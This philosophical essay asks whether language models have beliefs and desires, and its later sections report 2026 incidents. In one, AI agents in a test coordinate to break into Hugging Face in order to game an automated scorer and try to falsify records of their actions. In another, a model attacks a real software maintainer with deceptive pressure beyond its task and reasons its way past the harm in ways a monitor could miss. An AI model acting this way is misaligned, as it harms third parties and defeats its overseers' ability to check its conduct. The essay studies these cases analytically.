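When researchers replaced the representation of Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", so an internal representation of a place had helped produce its answer. A belief has to do more than this. A person's belief that it will rain works together with her desires, and she keeps it whoever asks her about it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe one camp that credits language models with humanlike capacities and another that explains their success by shallow pattern matching. They trace the dispute to older disagreements about what language and cognition are.

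### Representing the world and acting in it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of the two.

"Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) takes five conditions from existing theories of representation and concludes that language models meet all of them. An internal state should carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, take part in sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training. One of the paper's examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. Using a probe on the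 model's activations, researchers could predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers also trained the model without any of the games that began with one particular move. It played just as well in those games, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised its training data.

Critics call language models "stochastic parrots" because their developers train them only to predict the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that understanding physics is a good way to predict the next word in a physics textbook. They also describe a small network trained on a kind of addition. At first it memorised its examples, scoring 100 per cent on those but badly on new ones. With more training it learned a general method and then lost the memorised answers.

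They are more cautious about action. They don't think producing only text rules out acting, since a person who could only type could still have beliefs and desires. Their evidence includes the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. An early version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had already played the other role.

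Coding agents are better evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They break a large job into parts, write the code, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such a program believes a file contains a bug, wants to meet the user's specification and intends to fix the bug first. Goldstein and Levinstein are still unsure. One worry is that the user sets the agent's goal, although an employee's goals often come from her employer too. Another is that each session may start with no memory of the last, although the agent could still believe things during a session, and developers can give it a lasting memory. A more serious worry is that training for good behaviour may produce tendencies that vary with the prompt and have no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust representations, but leave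 open whether models also have robust dispositions to act.

They also answer an argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it may seem to have no beliefs. But its activations do change when a user corrects it or gives it new examples. On Helton's account, a model could therefore have beliefs that last only as long as a conversation, even if the information stored in its weights didn't count as belief.

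### An agent that plans a party

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reach a firmer conclusion about programs that add memory and planning to a language model. Their example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town, Smallville, in 2023. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The software records the agent's observations as sentences in a file. A language model then rates how important these memories are, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

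One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident of the town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into its plans. An observer who didn't know about the goal would have seen a long series of unrelated conversations.

Many philosophers hold that to want a party is to be disposed to act in ways that would produce a party if one's beliefs were true. The agent wants a party by that standard. It also wants one on Dennett's view, because attributing that goal to it makes its behaviour much easier to predict. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the agent's beliefs with sentences in the memory file, and its desires with sentences there that begin "You desire that".

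Theories that tie belief or desire to feeling give a different result. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something is partly a matter of being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen, so an agent that felt nothing would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely out of duty, without pleasure. They add that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious.

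The sentence about the party is more than a label, although McDermott's warning about naming a variable GOAL seems to apply to a file that contains the words "You desire". If an engineer replaced the sentence with "G0034", there would be no party, because the language model responds to the words themselves. The delivery robot would behave the same way if its labels were meaningless. The sentence still may not be a desire, since a novelist who read it in her notes could write sensible plans for a character without wanting a party herself.

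### A new name for Robespierre

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology that, like a library or a printing press, passes on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend a version of this idea and then raise a problem for it.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that even when a language model writes a sentence nobody has written before, the sentence can get its meaning from the human text that supplied the model's words. Similarly, a photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original did. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. If wind happened to blow sand into the shape of the same sentence, it would mean nothing, because the shape wouldn't come from human text.

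New names do not fit this account. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but the model can't have borrowed that reference from its training text if nobody there had used the name for him. A model can also draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, which did not exist before. On a standard theory, anyone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing, so the model's use of new names can be explained if it has intentions.

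The name's reference might come from someone else's intentions, perhaps those of a user who intends it to refer to whoever best fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a program generating prompts at random could happen to produce this one, and they think the name would still refer to Robespierre. They also don't think the name refers just because readers can learn something from the text. If a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and croaked only before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be using the English word.

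Not everyone will share Lederman and Mahowald's judgement about the random prompt, and they have some sympathy with the reply that the new names mean nothing while the rest of the text still has only borrowed meaning. They claim only that the examples are some evidence that models have intentions. They also have a simpler argument from prediction. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model will say that Lu teaches students and reads French. Predicting this from the model's internal values would be very hard, but it is easy if we assume that the model believes what the user said.

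### Whether a model can mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also hold that meaning requires intentions, but conclude that what models write has no meaning because models lack the right intentions. In their main example, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is, so her listeners will assume that she means the baseball bat. Yet most people would say that her statement is false, so her intention must settle which kind of bat she was talking about.

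Such an intention need not be conscious. On their account, Sita's thought about the animal only has to explain why she says what she says. They give several reasons why a model can't meet even this condition. The token for "bat" has the same number whichever kind of bat the word refers to. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens. The program chooses each token partly at random. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the subway, but they think a model has only information about which tokens tend to occur together.

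These reasons leave out much of what happens between the input and the output. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network updates the fixed vector for "bat" using the surrounding words, so "bat" can have different activations in sentences about caves and baseball. The Dallas experiment also counts against the claim about memory, because the model reached its answer through a state that stood for Texas. If a state with the right content explains what a model writes, the model seems to meet Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own condition. They could reply that vectors can be interpreted in endless ways, so nothing makes that state about Texas. But this reply is close to Searle's objection to computation, and one could say the same of patterns of firing neurons.

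Another worry is that a model trained only on text has had no contact with the things it writes about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very clever octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. They argue that when one islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus has no idea what it is. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen answer that words can refer to things without such contact. Someone who has read only the false claim that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic can still use the name to talk about Peano, because other people have used it for him.

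Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. To borrow a name, then, a speaker must intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen admit they have no clear argument that a model can have this intention, but they see none that it can't.

### Playing a part

Even if a model's sentences are meaningful, it may not believe them. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a conversational program as playing a part. We can then talk about the character's beliefs and goals without forgetting how unlike a human the system is. They compare the program to a performer in improvised theatre, because its character isn't fixed in advance. At each point it has a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, some more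 likely than others, and the range changes as the conversation continues.

Bayes' rule shows how this could work:

P(character | text so far) ∝ P(text so far | character) × P(character)

Suppose a model is continuing a sales conversation in which the salesman is initially 95 per cent likely to be honest and 5 per cent likely to be a swindler. The salesman then asks for payment in gift cards, which a swindler would do 20 per cent of the time and an honest salesman 1 per cent of the time. The odds of a swindler are now 0.05 × 0.2 to 0.95 × 0.01, or about even. The model does not have to calculate this explicitly, but the salesman should now be a swindler in about half of its possible continuations.

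The account helps explain why a slight change in a prompt can produce quite different opinions. It is a better fit for a model trained only to predict text than for one also trained to answer as a particular assistant, because that further training makes one character the default.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires, since it is hard to see how such variable behaviour could serve one goal. They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, all the variation may come from a single goal, such as pleasing the user, and a model that contradicts itself may sometimes be lying. Explaining contradictions as lies is risky, because almost any inconsistency can be explained that way.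 If we assume that a model is lying whenever its statements conflict, those statements tell us little about what it believes.

### When we know neither the beliefs nor the goals

Researchers who try to build lie detectors for AI systems have to work out what a model believes and wants, because they need examples in which they know that it is lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, treat beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two help us predict the third. We know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety, so we can often infer what they believe from what they do. With a language model, we see what it writes but have to guess both what it believes and what it wants.

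One of their examples comes from MASK, a test of honesty. The prompt makes the model a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents beneath the White House and knows of an incident that others don't know about. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that all the documents were secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention with a face like a mask. By MASK's rules the answer is dishonest. The same words fit several combinations of belief and desire:

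| What Gemini might believe | What it might want | What its answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| The President is really asking about a breach | To hide the breach | A lie |
| Someone has asked for a scene from a thriller | To write the scene well | A line of dialogue |
| The user wants it to follow the prompt, whether true or not | To do as the user wishes | Obedience to an instruction |

Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini was writing fiction. When they asked it to guess the job of a person who would write such a prompt, it very often answered "AI safety researcher" or "AI engineer". When they told it to stop role-playing, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again.

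They got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. It was very hard to make Gemini give up this identity without convincing evidence or a prompt designed to get round its training. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was honestly mistaken when it said "I am Qwen".

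Researchers can't easily avoid the problem by giving a model a known belief. Some have trained models on documents that treat a false claim as true, but this only sometimes makes a model believe the claim, and it works less well when the claim is implausible. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from how badly it plans. With language models, we are also unsure what the agent believes about its situation.

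Smith and colleagues think that AI agents may be easier to interpret than chatbots. The best evidence that a person is lying is often that her actions conflict with her words. In an ordinary conversation, a model only produces text, so if two of its statements conflict, an observer may not know which one to believe. If a coding agent edits a file and then reports that it left the file alone, the observer has stronger evidence, but still has to rule out innocent explanations such as forgetfulness.

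### Many beliefs and one desire

The philosopher Keith Frankish accepts that language models have beliefs but credits them with hardly any desires. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Asked further questions, it said that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that an admirer who wanted to visit the town where he married should go there. Frankish thinks that we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, although in another trial it answered Paris.

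Following Dennett, Frankish holds that we should attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People need to cooperate, so they want to inform, warn and comfort each other. A language model has no needs that informing anyone would satisfy, so Frankish attributes to it a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. Each move in this game is a reply that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear by human standards. On his view, when ChatGPT says where Balzac married, it is making a move in the game rather than telling the user something. Frankish describes models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

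But a model has no more need to play the chat game than to inform people, so its lack of needs can't justify attributing only the desire to play. Frankish's better argument is that this single desire predicts the model's replies as well as a larger set of desires would. He says the same might be true of people if we considered only what they say. We attribute more desires to people because their words fit with so much else they do. This reasoning now supports attributing more desires to some AI agents. When the travel program looks up a forecast and orders an umbrella, we can explain the order by a desire to get the traveller what she needs for her trip, but not by a desire to play the chat game.

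### States like belief

David Chalmers tries to set aside the question of whether language models have real beliefs and desires. He says a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it actually has the belief. Someone can therefore say that ChatGPT quasi-believes that Balzac married in Berdychiv without making any claim about consciousness.

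In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposes a research programme that would interpret a system's internal mechanisms, as well as its behaviour, in terms of attitudes to propositions. Ideally, researchers could log what the system believes and wants from moment to moment. He expects that they will need to replace "belief" and "desire" with more exact categories, including some for states that don't have the form of a sentence. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives a practical reason for such work. We often influence people by working out what they think and want, and researchers hope to steer language models in a similar way.

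Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this standard is too easy to meet. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, mostly turned its users' remarks into questions. By Chalmers's definition, one could say it quasi-desired to know more about them, yet Congdon feels the difference between ELIZA and a language model is not just a matter of degree. Lederman and Mahowald suggest a way to exclude ELIZA. We don't need to attribute a desire to it, because its simple rules predict its replies, including its mistakes, better than any desire would.

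Congdon also thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs. People who only want to predict what a model will do can put off that decision. It is more urgent for people who want to know whether a model can be harmed, because some theories of welfare hold that frustrating a genuine desire harms whoever has it.

### Who the believer is

If there are beliefs in a language model, they might belong to the trained network, to a copy of it running on particular computers, to a single conversation, or to the character that appears in the conversation. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's argument that the persisting partner in a conversation is an illusion. Birch points out that a data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and a data centre in Virginia the next, with only the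 transcript carried over. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, because the doctors are still different people however detailed the notes they pass on.

Keeling and Street reply that Birch's doctors have different memories and habits, whereas two copies of a model are exact duplicates. If the second doctor were a duplicate of the first, including memories, it would be much less clear that the patient had lost anything. This is a good reply, but they admit it doesn't cover a service that sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a larger one.

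Keeling and Street's main answer is that a user and a model create the character together, as each keeps track of what the other expects, and that the character was never inside the model. Two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons may similarly create a ruthless queen and a servile bard, each with beliefs that neither player has. Because we can't manageably predict the conversation without attributing beliefs to the character, Keeling and Street regard it as a real pattern in Dennett's sense, with a mind of its own that may or may not be conscious.

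They have to explain why the same isn't true of the volleyball that a castaway treats as a friend in the film *Cast Away*. They answer that a language model contributes by producing behaviour that fits the character. But if the model's contribution makes the difference, it isn't obvious why the user's contribution is necessary. An agent can work through the night with nobody talking to it, and its behaviour may be as easy to predict from beliefs and goals as when someone is.

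In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with an online shopping cart. Computers in several countries may track its contents, but the customer has a single cart that is real enough to hold her order.

The answer may depend on which belief we mean. A network treats Austin as the capital of Texas in almost any conversation, so if that is a belief, the network seems to have it. The information that a traveller is going to Bergen exists only in one conversation or in an agent's stored notes, so the network by itself has no such belief. Similarly, if Gemini believed that it was Qwen, the belief existed only in that conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein draw a related distinction between questions about representation, which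 mainly concern the language model, and questions about action, which mainly concern the chatbot built on it. A further question is whether a network has any desires that carry over from one conversation to the next.

### A test of preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such desires in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and asked language models which of two they would prefer, repeating each question and reversing the order of the options. They then checked whether a single set of utilities could account for all of a model's choices. In their analysis, the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and

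P(the model chooses x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The more capable models fitted this pattern better. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Answering every question by tossing a coin would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

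Critics doubt that such answers reveal what a model wants. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models express in surveys are highly unstable when the question format changes. Forcing a choice can also make a model appear to rank lives that it would call equally valuable if allowed to. Mazeika and colleagues tried to allow for indifference by presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders. If a model picks the first option both times, their method treats the outcomes as equally good. But a habit of picking the first option could hide a real preference.

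Even perfectly coherent answers would be weak evidence of desire. Someone who had studied French politics could consistently rank policies as a typical French voter would, without wanting any of them. A model that has learned from human text which outcomes people generally prefer could do the same, and Frankish would say it was playing the chat game well. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models increasingly chose high-utility outcomes when they answered open-ended questions, but these were still answers to questions. It would be better evidence if an agent did an unrelated task less well in order to bring about an outcome it had said it preferred.

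## Explaining what machines do by their motives

People already explain what machines do by what the machines want, whether or not philosophers think this is justified. Psychologists have studied when people do this with robots. In 2026, investigators had to consider the motives of AI agents that had attacked real organisations, because the right response depended partly on why the agents had attacked.

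### Photographs of a robot

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 photo stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. Each story had three photographs and two explanations, and participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible. In one story, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her, either because it understood that she wanted the ball or because it tracked the movements of her hand. In another, iCub leans towards an opponent's cards while he is looking away, either because it was trying to cheat or because it briefly lost its balance. The researchers converted the slider's position into a score from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental).

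The average score was 40.73, so people leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. But the averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78, and participants tended to push the slider towards one end or the other. Of the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 62 had an average below 50 and 27 had an average above it. Age, gender and education made no significant difference.

Marchesi and colleagues found that the average score was significantly above zero and concluded that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards robots. This test is very easy to pass, since someone who moved the slider at random would average 50. The differences between the stories are more informative. Nine stories scored above 50, and eight of them showed iCub with a person. The 13 stories with people in them averaged about 50, and the other 21 about 35. Marchesi and colleagues reported no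 difference between social and solitary scenes, but they tested whether participants' answers to the social scenes were correlated, which doesn't show whether those scenes scored higher on average. The explanations also differed from story to story, so something other than the presence of a person may have raised the scores.

iCub was the same in every story, so these differences can't come from the robot itself. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make a similar point about ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot. Its users credited it with understanding and empathy because of their own habits of interpretation. One evolutionary explanation of such habits is that mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator does little harm, while the opposite mistake may be fatal. Freire and colleagues suggest that fluent language affects people much as a face-like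 pattern in a cloud does, and that knowing they are talking to a computer may not prevent this. An attribution alone is therefore poor evidence of a mind, though Freire and colleagues add that this doesn't make every such attribution wrong.

### Attributing a mind without attributing reason

The philosopher Edoardo Datteri doubts that these studies measure the intentional stance at all. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (2026), he argues that the questionnaires test only whether people attribute mental states, not whether they also assume, as Dennett's observer does, that the system will act rationally.

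Datteri's main example is a robotic vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on as it turns towards the kitchen. Two observers may agree that it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. One assumes it will do whatever is most rational. The other thinks it follows a fixed rule of turning towards whichever room it believes contains the station when it wants to recharge. Both expect it to go to the kitchen. But if a bin is blocking the direct route to the station, the first observer will expect the machine to look for a way round, while the second has no reason to expect that. Either observer could have given the same answers about iCub.

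The rule can even be faulty. Suppose the machine believes that if today is Friday, it is laundry day, and also believes that it is laundry day. An observer who thinks it makes a particular reasoning error can predict that it will conclude that today is Friday, although this doesn't follow. Stich had complained that Dennett's account makes it hard to describe people who reason badly. Datteri takes no side in that dispute but thinks ordinary people may well see robots as having beliefs that interact mechanically.

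The mechanical answers are also less clear than they look. If iCub tracks a girl's hand, it presumably has an internal state that represents where the hand is, so a participant who chose that answer may still have attributed a state with content to the robot. Someone who chose "iCub was trying to cheat" may have found the description convenient without believing it.

Datteri thinks an experiment with infants comes closer to testing the attribution of rationality. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed one group of 12-month-olds a ball that curved round an obstacle to reach a certain place. Another group saw the ball take the same path with nothing in its way. The researchers then removed the obstacle. Infants in the first group were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curved path than when it took a new, straight one. They seem to have expected it to take the shortest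 route available.

For someone who has to deal with a machine, predicting what it will do matters more than the vocabulary used to describe it. In another of Datteri's examples, a pedestrian is crossing a road as a driverless car approaches. She may think that the car wants to avoid hurting her, but before she carries on, she also needs to know whether it will stop.

Explaining what machines do by their motives can be useful whatever is going on inside them. People who treat a complicated robot or a conversational program as if it had intentions can use skills they already have from dealing with each other, without having to believe that it has a mind like theirs. Defenders of this approach think it is the only workable one for people who aren't experts. They add the ethical condition that people should know they are dealing with a machine before the interaction begins.

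"Only" is too strong, because the owner of a vacuum cleaner can learn the rule about the docking station and do well with it. The argument is stronger for agents that do many kinds of work in situations nobody has prepared for. Even then, it depends on the expectations being right. The questionnaire did not test this, because participants were explaining stories that had already ended.

### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

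In July 2026, some of the many AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The main outside account of the agents' reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

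METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers to the test. The best evidence is that they had little to gain from stealing answers or solutions. Within hours of making contact with each other, they had worked out how to produce the required answer to any of their tasks without solving it. Many also had a task that was impossible because of an error in the test, and were already confident that it had no legitimate solution.

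The agents carried on because they believed that the scorer would check how they had got the answer and disqualify them for cheating. They had inferred this from a paper about the test, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. An observer who knew how the scorer worked, and assumed that the agents knew too, would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. Their days of further work make sense only if we attribute the false belief to them. Dennett had this kind of explanation in mind, and I can't see how anyone could have given a manageable account of the episode without it.

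The agents' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. Some gave other reasons, including finding solutions to particular tasks and getting access to shared equipment.

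This second kind of evidence is weaker, because what an agent writes may not reflect what causes its behavior. The investigators also had more than a thousand very long records, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The argument from what the agents being studied already had doesn't require believing anything those agents wrote, but it does require that the investigators reconstructed the order of events correctly.

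The motive that explains the attack as a whole may not be the motive of every agent involved. Of 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in. METR reports that they did so because they thought the research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, although the agents that recruited them often picked ones with little left to lose. Similarly, a general may order an attack to capture a bridge, while many of the soldiers go because their friends are going. The general's motive explains the purpose of the attack, but predicting which soldiers will join the next one requires knowing what their friends will do.

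The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. It matters whether they meant to fool a program or their human supervisors, because an agent that wants to deceive its supervisors is likely to do so elsewhere. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about falsifying records always concerned the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

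METR also noticed that the agents showed no interest in altering the record of their reasoning, where their plans were easy to read. This doesn't necessarily mean that they weren't hiding from people. One agent wondered whether anything was recording its thoughts at all, and if the others assumed that nothing was, they had no reason to alter the record, whoever they were hiding from.

### Judging one thing and doing another

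The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test and used deception to pressure the person who maintained it. No harm resulted. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

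During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have honestly mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulation with no internet connection. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

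After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and go beyond its task. But it went on attacking as often as before, and even with all 16 edits it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 runs out of 25. Those 3 attacks are alarming, but the other 22 runs show that the model did not simply ignore the summary. It usually stopped when the summary told it to, even though it had not stopped when the summary only contained facts that gave it an excellent reason to.

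Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it was more likely to suspect that someone was testing its alignment.

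People also act in ways that don't match what they say, and we only sometimes conclude that they don't believe it. If a man insists that the ice on a pond is safe but walks round it, we doubt that he believes it. If a smoker says that cigarettes are killing her and lights another, we usually accept that she believes it and explain the cigarette by her craving. A woman whose office has moved may drive to the old building out of habit. She would have given the right address if asked, so she had the belief, but it did not guide her driving.

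Mythos 5 may be like the smoker, believing that the attack will hurt someone but wanting the data more. This would explain both its answers and its conduct, but not why it kept arguing, often very badly, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. A human who used such an assistant would have had the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them were arguments that the maintainer was simulated.

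Careless reasoning would probably have produced mistakes in both directions, so Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model persuades itself that its plan is acceptable. An agent that was completely indifferent to real people would not need such arguments. The model therefore seems to have given some weight to harm to real people, or at least to the rule against it.

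The comparison with the woman driving to work fits other runs better. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In the rest, the question of harm apparently never came up. The comparison is still imperfect, because the woman would turn round as soon as someone mentioned her new address, while Mythos 5 continued despite 16 reminders in its own notes.

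The model could also be like the man at the pond, with conduct that shows what it really takes to be true. Its answers would then be only what a well-behaved assistant would say when asked, as one might expect if the model is playing a part. This is hard to rule out because the maintainer in the replay really was simulated. A model that suspected this might give the answer the notes invited but act on its suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

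I don't think the evidence supports any one of these readings for all the runs. Datteri's distinction suggests a way to describe the model without choosing between them. We can say that Mythos 5 has information about the maintainer that governs its answers to direct questions but has much less influence on what it does in the middle of a long task. This description is useful for prediction, but it is closer to the fixed rule for the vacuum cleaner than to an account of an agent's reasons. In practical reasoning, a belief that someone will get hurt has to be available when the agent is deciding what to do, so information that comes up only in interviews functions only partly as a belief.

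METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway. The record of the same run contains both this judgement and the decision to join, so we can't explain their conduct by saying that they never considered whether they should. They seem to have had a reason not to join and given other reasons more weight, as people often do when they act badly.

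The difference matters to anyone who supervises such systems, because a program that reads an agent's reasoning can raise an alarm if the agent admits there that it is doing something wrong. If the agent has persuaded itself that nobody real is involved, its reasoning may look innocent. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident of its own, in which, for this reason, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did.

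### Whether the same reasons operate everywhere

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training may have influenced how Mythos 5 answers direct questions more than how it behaves in long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked detailed information about the training. Other research from Anthropic is relevant, but its results are mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a separate test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Models trained directly on cases like those in the test did better on the test but no better in separate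 audits.

Advising someone is quite a different task from acting, so a habit learned in one would not obviously help in the other. The improvement is easier to understand if the models had learned considerations that apply to both. If so, "it refused because the plan would have hurt someone" could be a true explanation in situations the training never covered. Training on the test cases seems to have taught the models something narrower, much as the small network memorised its sums before it learned to add.

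But Mythos 5 also gave good answers about what it should do. A short fictional dilemma may be closer to a request for advice than to hours of work on a difficult problem, so doing well on the dilemma doesn't guarantee doing well during the work. Lindsey's December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team is more pessimistic. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

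If that is the usual outcome, there may be no single set of reasons that belongs to a model. An observer who learns from conversations that a model cares about honesty has learned something true about how it behaves in conversations, but it may behave differently elsewhere, just as a man who is brave at sea may be terrified of dogs. Hurley thought animals could have reasons that operate in only one part of their lives, and the same could be true of a language model. The explanation "it did this because it values honesty" would then need to mention the setting.

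Researchers could test how broadly a particular reason influences a model's choices by presenting the same choice as a request for advice, as a story, and as an obstacle midway through a long task. They would then change one relevant fact, such as whether a real person would be hurt, and see whether the model's choice changes in all three cases.
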